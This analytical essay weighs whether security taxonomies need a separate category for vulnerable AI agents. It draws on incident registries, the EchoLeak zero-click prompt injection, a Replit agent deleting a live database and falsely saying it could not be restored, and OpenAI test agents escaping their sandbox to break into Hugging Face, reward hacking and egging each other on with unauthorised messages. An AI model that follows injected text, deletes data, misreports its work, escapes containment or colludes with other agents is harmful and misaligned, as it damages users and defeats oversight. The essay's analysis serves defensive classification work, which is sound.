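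Add-ons are another gap. A skill for OpenClaw is a folder containing written instructions, which OpenClaw puts into the model's prompt. One skill, published as a Yahoo Finance tool, included instructions for installing a supposedly required helper program that was actually malware. The agent would pass these instructions on to the user, who might trust them because they came from the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings, but it comes from a GitHub issue, not from any of the 470 advisories. No code in OpenClaw had malfunctioned, and under the less strict version of OpenClaw's policy, malicious behaviour by an add-on the user has installed and trusted isn't enough for a security report.

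Such cases may be common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces for prompt injection, data theft, privilege escalation and supply chain risks. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, or about 8,100. The scanner was automated and relied partly on a language model, so some of these findings are probably false alarms. But even if nine in ten were wrong, about 800 vulnerable skills would remain, compared with 28 advisories for OpenClaw's entire system of plugins and skills.

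Testers who attack agents directly also find different weaknesses from those in the advisories. Microsoft's red team was very successful with attacks that planted misleading material early in a session. Most of the systems could not detect these attacks because no single step looked clearly abnormal. The attacks would also be hard to describe in an advisory, since there may be no faulty line of code to name and no version that fixes the problem.

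## What incident records and three cases show

Incident records can capture problems that never get an advisory. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It also matches the records with OWASP's list for agents, which tests fairly directly whether the list's headings cover what happens in practice.

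### What the registry contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and had 487 after merging duplicates. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

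Many of the records are incidents only in a loose sense. In 285 of them, somebody disclosed a flaw or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of those involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. The other 202 records comprise 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild and 92 failures with no attacker, and 179 of the 202 involved realised harm.

One field records the part that the AI system played:

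| Value | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the consequential action itself | 380 | 124 |
| AI as target | Somebody attacked or exposed the system, but it didn't take the consequential action | 69 | 29 |
| Human acted on output | A person took the consequential action because of what the system produced | 36 | 31 |
| Elicitation only | Somebody only got a response out of the system | 2 | 0 |

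This field doesn't separate compromised agents from rogue ones. The email assistant would be recorded under "agent acted" whether it sent the contract because of a stranger's message or to get a better price. To tell the two apart, a reader also needs the field for how the event was discovered, which shows that 82 of the 380 agents acted without an attacker.

The role is also hard to judge. Kumar and colleagues, who designed the field, marked it as debatable in 113 records. By subtraction, these are 65 of the 380 records under "agent acted" (17%) and 48 of the 107 in which they decided that the agent had not acted (45%).

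### Every record fits OWASP's list, and most fit more than once

Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one of the ten codes in OWASP's agent list to each of 451 records. They treated the other 36 as outside the list's scope. Most of those 36 were failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI.

The several hundred public cases all fit under OWASP's ten existing headings, which supports the view that the list covers what happens to agents. If agents often failed in ways that OWASP had overlooked, some of these cases would probably not fit. An eleventh heading for vulnerable agents would therefore have no unclassified cases to cover.

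The result is less impressive than it sounds, though, partly because broad headings make complete coverage much easier to achieve. Kumar and colleagues used written rules to assign many of the codes, and 175 records got their codes from the rules alone. Some of these rules are broad. The one for "Rogue Agents", for instance, covers any agent that behaves harmfully outside its authorised scope, including one that an attacker operates. The registry also sorts events by how they began, using seven specific headings and "other", and 113 of the 487 records are in "other".

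OWASP also wrote this list specifically for agents. The mapping doesn't show whether the web list or the CWE would have covered the same events, so someone who favours a separate list for agents could also cite it.

The same mapping is evidence against treating the headings as separate kinds of incident. Of the 451 records, 350 (78%) received more than one code, and there were 964 assignments in all, or 2.14 per record. The codes tend to describe parts of an event, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal and the agent then misusing a legitimate tool. A "vulnerable agent" category would probably add a third label to records that already have two rather than identify a separate group of incidents.

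Some of this overlap comes from the method, because the rules added codes to those a person had already chosen. Older categories also overlap. Akhond and colleagues' reports about OpenClaw averaged about 1.5 CWE labels each, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the cases and rules were different.

Kumar and colleagues report only how often each code occurs. Data on which codes occur together would be more informative. For example, if goal hijacking almost never appeared without tool misuse, OWASP might consider merging the two.

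The registry also provides little evidence on whether most of the danger comes from excessive permissions. It lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't show whether a safeguard held. These records are therefore not enough to determine how many incidents ordinary restrictions would have prevented.

The records also can't show whether people apply the labels consistently. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check could catch mistakes but not measure whether two people would independently choose the same labels.

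Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. They say that the OWASP codes can't show how common each mechanism is. But on the registry's website, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the security company Enkrypt AI tells readers that a simple query can settle whether goal hijacking accounts for most incidents in the wild.

### Failures with no attacker

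Of the 92 failures with no attacker, 87 caused realised harm. Only some of the 92 involved the kind of agent that security lists cover. By subtraction, 44 were failures of physical machines without generative AI, and in another 10 the AI system didn't take the consequential action itself. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system took the consequential action, and 34 of those failures caused harm.

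The registry has 81 cases in which a generative system acted and somebody suffered a consequence. About two in five involved no attacker, and a category limited to attacks on agents would leave all of those out.

These figures depend on what gets reported, so they aren't rates. A failure with no attacker usually becomes public because it hurt somebody, while researchers also publish flaws that have caused no harm. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

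Security tests can miss this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case includes an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns. An agent could pass all of them and still delete its user's files when no attacker is involved.

### Three cases near the border

Three well-documented cases test where a category for vulnerable agents would begin and end. They differ in whether there was an attacker and in what part the agent played:

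| Case | Attacker | Agent's part | OWASP's agent list | Flaw behind the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes, in a demonstration | Target, then instrument | Agent Goal Hijack | Injection |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | None | Source of harm | Rogue Agents, Tool Misuse | Unnecessary privileges |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | No human attacker | Source of harm; other agents also influenced some of them | Rogue Agents | Conventional flaws in the systems that the agents broke into |

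### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other programs, to leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and produce an answer that caused the recipient's software to send internal information to the attacker.

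Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and Aim published it in June. According to Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been attacked. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstration.

Copilot was first the target, because the attacker manipulated it, and then the instrument, because it used its access against its own user. The attack was nearly the same as the one on the email assistant, except that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Ravia calls Copilot a chatbot that retrieves documents. Kumar and colleagues give it the lowest of their four levels of autonomy because it only responded to a user's question.

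So Copilot may not have been an agent under a strict definition. Sotiropoulos and colleagues still use EchoLeak as their example of Agent Goal Hijack. That makes sense, because the model treated an outsider's text as an instruction, just as it would have in an assistant with a mail tool. But a category that depends on whether a system counts as an agent could separate two attacks with the same cause.

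Several existing entries already cover EchoLeak. Ravia finds that it touches three entries in OWASP's list for language-model applications and fits best under prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match the steps of the attack to five entries from that list and five from OWASP's 2021 web list: Injection, Broken Access Control, Insecure Design, server-side request forgery, and logging and monitoring failures. OWASP wrote the web list for ordinary applications, yet Reddy and Gujral could match nearly every step to it. Some of the matches are loose, however, since "Insecure Design" would fit almost any successful attack.

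The weakness label has been less stable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists command injection, CWE-77. In the current record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft uses CWE-74, a broader entry for injection in general. Neither record uses CWE-1427, MITRE's narrower entry for prompt injection, although MITRE had published it before Aim found the flaw. Anyone who searches for CWE-1427 will therefore miss a very well-documented prompt injection in a commercial product.

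Even the flaw's severity score depends on what counts as part of the assistant. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and NIST's database scored it 7.5, partly because Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and NIST judged that it didn't. That judgment depends on whether Copilot and the documents it can read count as one system that the attacker broke into, or whether Copilot was a way into a separate system.

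Ravia thinks the existing categories are too coarse and proposes a narrower one, "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from an untrusted source gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He cites the precedent of buffer overflows, where specialists gave a separate name to the kind that occurs in the stack, a part of memory. He says the narrower term was extremely important in developing a defence specific to that kind.

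This is a good precedent for subdividing prompt injection, though the defence presumably came more from understanding how stack overflows work than from naming them. The precedent doesn't support a category for vulnerable agents, which would be broader than prompt injection. Ravia's own comparison is with an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected resources, which is Hardy's confused deputy. His team also developed a product to stop scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to want them recognised as a distinct problem.

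Microsoft's remedies were partly conventional. Reddy and Gujral write that the company began removing certain links and images from outside content, and that its patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options can keep an attacker's email from reaching the model, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. Neither change gives the model a reliable way to distinguish instructions from the content of an email.

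### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SaaStr says the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, according to Fortune (2025), but he recovered it himself. In a post that NDTV quotes, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

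No attacker was involved, so the incident would not fit in a list of attack techniques. The agent was the source of the harm, which makes it a rogue agent, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the incident under Rogue Agents. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, it would also count as Tool Misuse, which covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges.

A weakness list would cover the Replit incident, because the agent had direct access to the live database while it was still developing the application. SaaStr considers this the biggest problem, and CWE-250, the entry for unnecessary privileges, describes it well. Replit's main response was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its system for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These are ordinary engineering measures that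 don't change the language model.

The same flaw could have let an attacker delete the database by hiding an instruction in a file that the agent read. Separating the databases would have prevented that too. A taxonomy that separated attacks on agents from accidents would put this flaw in both categories. The heading about privileges is the useful one for the developer who has to fix it.

Privileges explain only part of what went wrong. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, with no software to enforce it. Existing lists already have entries for missing controls like this. The false statement about recovery was a separate failure, and OWASP's closest heading for it is probably Misinformation. The consequences could have been serious if Lemkin had accepted the answer and given up.

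"Rogue Agents" connects the deletion, the ignored freeze and the false statement, which could help a researcher find similar cases, but it gives a developer much less idea of what to fix. It also implies more about the cause than anyone has established. SaaStr says the deletion followed database queries that returned nothing, which may mean the agent misread the state of the database.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

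In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for solutions to the test. They obtained a limited amount of internal data and several credentials.

Hugging Face at first thought an ordinary attacker had used an unusual tool. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an "autonomous agent framework" and discusses whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

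That announcement changed the case from an attack that used agents to a failure with no human attacker, although the events on Hugging Face's servers were the same. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions, but those records showed what the agents had done to it, not who had started them or why. As a result, a rogue system looked like an attacker's even though the logs were good. Under Cisco's rule about outside instructions, poor logs could cause the opposite error by making an attack look like an accident.

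Labels based on the method were correct from the start. The agents used stolen credentials, ran code on servers and moved from one system to another, and existing lists of attack techniques already include all three. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from the security research group SANS Internet Storm Center, attributes the novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy, not its techniques. The flaws were also familiar. One flaw at Hugging Face was a template injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as part of a template. The company fixed it without needing to know whose agents had found it.

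The existing security entries describe the damage to Hugging Face well but are less useful for explaining why OpenAI's agents caused it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating on the test as a primary cause, along with persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An entry on template injection would not lead anyone to one of OpenAI's remedies, which is to train agents to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task can't be done.

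This supports having an entry on rogue agents, which several lists already have. Cisco's "Reward Hacking" matches the cheating, and OWASP's "Rogue Agents" covers the case as a whole. AI safety taxonomies offer other headings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses a loss-of-control framework and classifies the case as unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal in circumstances where its developers didn't intend it to. None of these headings requires the agents to have been vulnerable.

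The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't authorised. In one case, an agent paused after noting that an action on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first continued. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part.

The agent that continued is hard to classify. Like a compromised agent, it acted under another agent's influence, but no attacker was behind the message. Kumar and colleagues' rule for Agent Goal Hijack requires content from an attacker. Their rule for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication requires someone to have injected, faked or otherwise interfered with a message, but this message was genuine. Microsoft's entry for false claims of authority between agents is the closest match, since the second agent had no right to authorise anything.

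This is probably the best candidate in the three cases for something that existing lists describe poorly. But it involves groups of agents, so it fits MIT's multi-agent subdomain better than a general category for vulnerable agents. It may also be uncommon in products that people use. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

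Incidents like these also raise the question of whose harm to record. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties, because the agents also compromised its own research systems. The principal is also the victim in the email attack, but a stranger is responsible for that attack, whereas OpenAI had asked for a hacking exercise that then went far beyond its request.

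The three cases suggest that a separate field for the agent's role would need to be more flexible than a single choice between tool, target and source of harm. EchoLeak needs two values, because Copilot was first the target and then the tool. The Hugging Face record would have needed a correction on 21 July, when the agents turned out not to be an attacker's tool, but an editor could have changed that one field and left the stolen credentials and the template injection under their existing headings.

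## A study that would show whether existing categories suffice

No published study appears to have asked people to classify the same cases with and without a category for vulnerable agents. Such a study could help decide whether the existing categories suffice, agents need a new one, or every record needs a separate field for agent involvement. Researchers have already tried parts of this method, and their results show where it could go wrong.

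### Choosing the records

A reasonable sample might be 400 records from at least ten products. Choosing them at random would produce very few useful cases. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* started with 2,888 vulnerabilities from open-source AI projects and found only 41 that an attacker could exploit only if a language model was involved. A random sample of 400 from that collection would include about six of them. The researchers should therefore sample agent cases separately and add a similar number of conventional flaws, preferably from the same products.

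The study also needs to include some flaws in applications that use a language model without tools, such as the program that scores CVs. If these flaws resemble the agent cases, the important feature is the model, and a category for agents would leave out similar flaws in other applications.

No product should supply more than about a tenth of the sample. Otherwise OpenClaw would dominate it.

Selective disclosure is harder to deal with. Advisories are more likely to cover flaws that developers can patch, so the sample should also include incident records, red-team findings and reports that maintainers rejected as out of scope. Even then, the sample would contain only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, so the study could show how well the categories describe known cases, but not how common each kind of attack is. If advisories and incident records gave different results, the researchers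 should report them separately.

Someone outside the coding team should then remove the existing label from each record. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), a study of flaws in a technology for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, did this with records that already had an official CWE label. The new labels matched the official ones 81% of the time, so even for ordinary software, people who can't see the old label will sometimes choose a different one.

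A separate team should record whether an agent was involved. A rule in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) could help, although it was written for classifying research papers. A threat is "inherited" if it works the same way against a model on its own, "amplified" if the agent makes it more successful or extends its reach, and "agent-native" if it requires something like memory or tools. The email attack could be amplified or agent-native, because prompt injection works on chatbots but sending the contract requires a tool. The survey acknowledges that reasonable coders could disagree about this boundary. Asking the simpler question of whether the harm depended on a model choosing an action would probably be more reliable.

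### Coding with and without the new category

The researchers would randomly divide the coders into two groups. One group would use an existing list, such as the CWE, and the other would use the same list plus a "vulnerable agent" category with a written definition. Each coder would use only one list, because coders who have used the new category can't forget about it. At least two coders in each group would label every record independently before discussing any.

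Both groups should be able to answer "none of these fits", with a sentence explaining what is missing. Without this option, coders would have to put every incident in a listed category, and any list would seem complete. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead that OWASP list, compared the automatic classifier behind its incident data with a human reviewer's labels for 1,200 incidents. About 38% of these incidents belonged outside the list, but the classifier assigned every one of them to a category.

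Coders trained on one list may also apply its categories too readily. Someone who knows OWASP's agent list will probably look for a hijacked goal, while someone who works with the CWE will look for a missing check. The study should recruit both kinds of people, divide them evenly between the groups, and test whether their backgrounds predict their labels.

Practice helps annotators, provided the practice cases aren't in the sample. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which classified 547 GitHub issues about coding agents, two additional annotators trained on 100 issues before the team coded the rest independently. They could also propose new categories as they went, which is a good way to find cases a list has missed.

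People should assign the labels that decide the study's result. Language models would be cheaper and could help find candidate records, but they are unreliable for some categories. Lambros and Wilson had three models vote on each incident. When the models chose Prompt Injection, they were right about 93% of the time, but when they chose Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concerns the databases that models search, they were right only 13% of the time. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that agreement between language models is no substitute for agreement between people.

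### Records that no specific entry fits

The simplest measure is the share of records that the existing list doesn't describe well:

misfit share = (records labelled "none of these fits" + records with only a catch-all label) / all records

Catch-all labels such as "improper access control" count as misfits because, as with the OpenClaw reports, they can make a list look complete while giving the reader very little information.

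The conventional records are the baseline, and their labels are less reliable than one might expect. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an AI tool that reads a vulnerability's code and patch and chooses the best CWE entry. They used it to check the labels of 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities in the US national database. Only 49.7% of the labels matched the tool's choice exactly. Another 31.4% were defensible alternatives, and 3.6% contradicted the evidence. More than 16% of the labels were entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling vulnerabilities.

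The tool chose the correct entry for 85 of 100 test cases, so the true rate of exact matches may be somewhat higher than 49.7%. Still, the results show that a misfit share of, say, 20% among agent records would be weak evidence for a separate category if the share among conventional records were 18%.

The choice of list matters too. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of security tasks for AI agents, covers 185 CWE entries, and 71 of them (38%) aren't in any category of OWASP's 2025 web list. Those 71 include most of the CWE's memory errors, which have nothing to do with agents. A study that used the web list would therefore find many misfits even among vulnerabilities that don't involve agents.

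*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* is the closest existing test of coverage. Two of its authors labelled 100 advisories with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and used "miscellaneous" for those that didn't fit. The paper doesn't report how many were miscellaneous, but its other figures imply a range. The coders assigned OWASP headings 136 times, and 37 advisories had more than one heading. Based on the table of which headings occurred together, those 37 must account for 89 to 92 of the assignments. The remaining 44 to 47 assignments must each belong to a different advisory, which leaves 16 to 19 of the 100 advisories as miscellaneous.

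The paper found no new type of coding mistake, so a misfit share of 16% to 19% may not support a new category. The misfits may be ordinary flaws in software that happens to include a language model, which a list of language-model risks need not cover. To find out, somebody would have to read the misfits and look for a common cause.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agent security project had the highest coverage score, 65.3%. This score is probably an average rating on the paper's three-point scale. It can't be the share of threats covered, because the paper also says that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any of its nine threat groups.

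An AI model generated the threats in that comparison, with expert review. The researchers' prompts required it to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems. Existing frameworks will look incomplete against a list of threats chosen for being new, so records of real cases are a fairer test.

### Agreement between coders

If the new category is clear, coders should agree at least as often with it as without it. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both label nearly everything "injection" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

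kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As an invented example, suppose coders using the existing list agree on 80% of records and would agree on 35% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69. With the new category, they agree on 84% and would agree on 30% by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.77.

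The new category seems to help here, but the improvement of 0.08 is about the same as the margin of error with 400 records. Researchers would need more records, or more coders per record, to be confident of an improvement this small.

Kappa can also be low when a category is rare, even if two people almost always agree. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had two people classify responses to 300 AI incidents. They agreed in 97% of cases on whether a response involved courts or law enforcement, and equally often on whether it involved protections against conflicts of interest. But kappa was 0.91 for the first label and 0.17 for the second. Only ten responses got the conflict-of-interest label from either person, and only one got it from both. Nearly all their agreement was on cases where the label obviously didn't apply.

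The same thing happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compared AI judges with human annotators on coding agents' violations. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading but slightly below zero for two kinds of violation that rarely occurred. If the sample contained only a few vulnerable agents, a low kappa could mean that the category was vague or only that it was rare. This is another reason to include many agent cases and publish the raw counts for each category.

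Several recent studies have measured agreement on related material. Akhond and colleagues measured it for their OpenClaw reports. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) had a second reviewer classify a sample of research papers by vulnerability type. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified silent failures, in which an agent system goes wrong without an obvious error.

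| Study | What people classified | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | 100 advisories, under OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications | 0.76 |
| Akhond and colleagues | 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* | 15 papers on agent security | 0.88 |
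| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | 29 possible silent failures | 0.66 |

*Iterative Audit Convergence* also cites an earlier kappa of 0.88 among human coders who used 14 categories of multi-agent failure.

These results suggest that people can classify agent cases fairly consistently after some preparation. They don't show which list is best, because the studies used different material and different numbers of categories. Papers are probably easier to classify than advisories, since their authors usually name the attack. Akhond and colleagues' figures may also partly reflect agreement on whether a report belonged in the study at all, which is easier to decide than which CWE entry it fits.

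Other studies of agents haven't measured whether people agree on the type of threat. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated the severity of 25 threats to a payment system for agents and chose the same band in about 92% of comparisons, but they didn't classify the threats by type. Chen and colleagues had no independent second coder for their taxonomy. They recommend that future studies have at least one and measure kappa on a random 20% of the sample.

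High agreement among coders wouldn't be enough to justify a category. They would agree almost perfectly on whether a product's name starts with a vowel, but that isn't a useful way to classify vulnerabilities.

### Records that need several labels

The study should also count how many records need more than one label, because a new category might only add another label to records that already have one. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, 37 of the 100 advisories had several OWASP headings. Kumar and colleagues also allowed several codes per record when they coded their incident registry with OWASP's agent list, and they note that the list's categories overlap.

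Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of records need several labels under the existing list. If adding the new category raises that share to 65%, coders are mostly using "vulnerable agent" alongside "injection" or "unnecessary privileges", so it is working as a field rather than a category. If the share falls to 30%, the new category is replacing combinations of labels that coders had used to describe one problem.

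A falling share could be misleading, though. Coders might drop "unnecessary privileges" because "vulnerable agent" seems to cover it, and a developer could no longer tell from the record what to fix. The researchers should therefore check which labels disappeared.

Some cases fit more than one category even when coders are careful. In a "rug pull", a tool changes its behaviour after a user has started to trust it. *MCP-38* (2026) finds that rug pulls fall under several headings in OWASP's agent list but fit none of them precisely. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a political deepfake video, which is misleading content, a deliberate misuse of AI and possibly a way around a filter that checks only text. They found that neither people nor models could reliably separate those three categories. For such cases, coders should record every label that applies, and the researchers should calculate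 kappa separately for each label.

### Whether agent involvement predicts the fix

The strongest argument for treating agents separately is that they need different remedies. The study can test this by asking how much someone who already knows a record's category would learn about the right fix from being told that an agent was involved. Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional mutual information:

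I(F; A | C) = H(F | C) − H(F | A, C)

F is whether the category's standard fix works, A is whether an agent was involved, and C is the existing category. H is uncertainty in bits. If a fix works in a share p of cases, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 1 bit when the fix works half the time and 0 when it always or never works.

Here is an invented example with 80 records labelled "injection", for which the standard fix is better handling of input:

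| Records | Number | Input handling works | Uncertainty about the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without knowing whether an agent was involved | 80 | 44 (55%) | 0.99 bits |
| Conventional software | 40 | 36 (90%) | 0.47 bits |
| Agents | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.72 bits |

A developer who knows only that a record describes an injection flaw can do little better than guess whether input handling will fix it. Knowing whether an agent was involved would be useful, because it reduces the average uncertainty by about 0.40 bits, to (0.47 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.60 bits.

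The result depends heavily on how specific the existing labels are. If the coders had used CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, for all 40 agent cases and ordinary injection entries for the rest, the labels would already have separated the two groups, and recording agent involvement would have added nothing. Broad labels leave so much uncertainty that almost any extra field looks informative. The researchers should therefore decide before coding starts to require the most specific entry that fits.

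Chance also adds some measured information, especially in small categories. It would add about 0.01 bits on average with 80 records, but nearly 0.1 with eight. The researchers can check for this by randomly shuffling the "agent" marks within each category many times and counting how often the shuffled data yields at least as much information as the real data.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* has the best existing evidence on fixes. It compared the 41 vulnerabilities that involve a model's behaviour with 75 conventional ones in similar software. Developers' patches changed a median of 43 lines for the model-related vulnerabilities and 14 for the conventional ones. On average, AI repair tools fixed 26% of the model-related vulnerabilities and 37% of the conventional ones.

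In one of the 41 cases, a model wrote database queries, and an attacker could get it to include a command that created files. An AI repair tool blocked queries containing words on a list of dangerous ones, including "attach", but this also blocked harmless queries. The developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded. This fits the idea that checking text works less well when a model writes it, and that limiting what the next program will do works better.

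But a fix that takes more work isn't necessarily a different kind of fix. The comparison also doesn't hold the category constant. Injection and code execution made up most of the 41 cases but a much smaller share of the other 75, so the type of flaw could explain some of the difference. And a model that writes database queries may not be an agent. The paper's data could still be a useful start, because it includes tests for all 116 vulnerabilities.

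Those tests matter because F should record whether a fix worked, and an advisory can be wrong about that. A fix should count only if it stops the original attack and its variants while the software still does its job. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) reports a case in which an agent framework's fix blocked the reported attack but left a second route to the same flaw open until a later version. Testing 400 fixes this way would be expensive, so the researchers could test a random sample from each category.

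A fix for an agent can also work with one model and fail with another. *SkillSecurer* (2026) rewrote unsafe instructions in agents' add-ons and tested the add-ons with several models. The unsafe behaviour occurred in 13 of 30 runs before the changes and 3 of 30 afterwards. In one of those three runs, the new instructions correctly told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's approval, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did not follow them and carried on.

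The researchers should therefore test each fix with several current models and record which models they used. If newer models are much better at ignoring malicious instructions, a fix that fails today might succeed next year, and agent involvement would become less informative. The researchers could repeat the tests annually.

### Deciding what the results mean

The researchers should publish their decision rule before anyone codes a record, because with four measures, supporters of each answer could probably find one that favored it. Lambros and Wilson did something similar when they tested whether a better classifier would change OWASP's incident ranking. They decided beforehand that a new model had to beat the existing classifier's accuracy and pass a significance test. None of the four models met both conditions, so the ranking did not change.

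The table below shows a possible rule for this study. The thresholds are invented, and the first, second and fourth rows apply only to categories with at least 40 records.

| Result | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| Agent involvement adds less than 0.05 bits in every category, and misfits are about as common among agent records as among conventional ones | Keep the existing categories |
| Agent involvement adds at least 0.1 bits in at least half of the categories | Add a separate field |
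| At least 20 misfits from three or more products share a cause, and the same fix works for most of them | Add a new category |
| Agent involvement adds at least 0.1 bits, but only in one or two categories | Add narrower entries within those categories |
| Anything else | No change until a larger study |

A separate field makes sense when the information gain is spread across many categories, because a taxonomy would otherwise have to split each one into an agent version and a conventional version. If the gain is only in injection, as it might be in the invented example, a narrower entry such as CWE-1427 would be enough. The average across all records can hide this difference, because a gain of 0.40 bits in one of five equally large categories and a gain of 0.08 bits in all five both average 0.08 bits.

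A new category needs a group of cases that fit no existing category and share a cause. Cases with unrelated causes would show only that the existing list has gaps. Requiring cases from three products prevents one badly designed agent from justifying a category, and requiring a common fix ensures that the label would be useful to a developer.

Maintainers could use kappa and the number of labels to check a new category that met these conditions. If coders agreed with each other less often when the category was available, or nearly always applied it alongside the same existing label, the maintainers should rewrite the definition and test it again on fresh records.

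Several rows could apply at once. The study might find that a separate field is useful in most categories and that a group of misfits needs its own entry. That entry might not be called "vulnerable agent". If the misfits all involved an agent that mistook another agent's permission for its user's, for example, the maintainers should name the category after that mistake.
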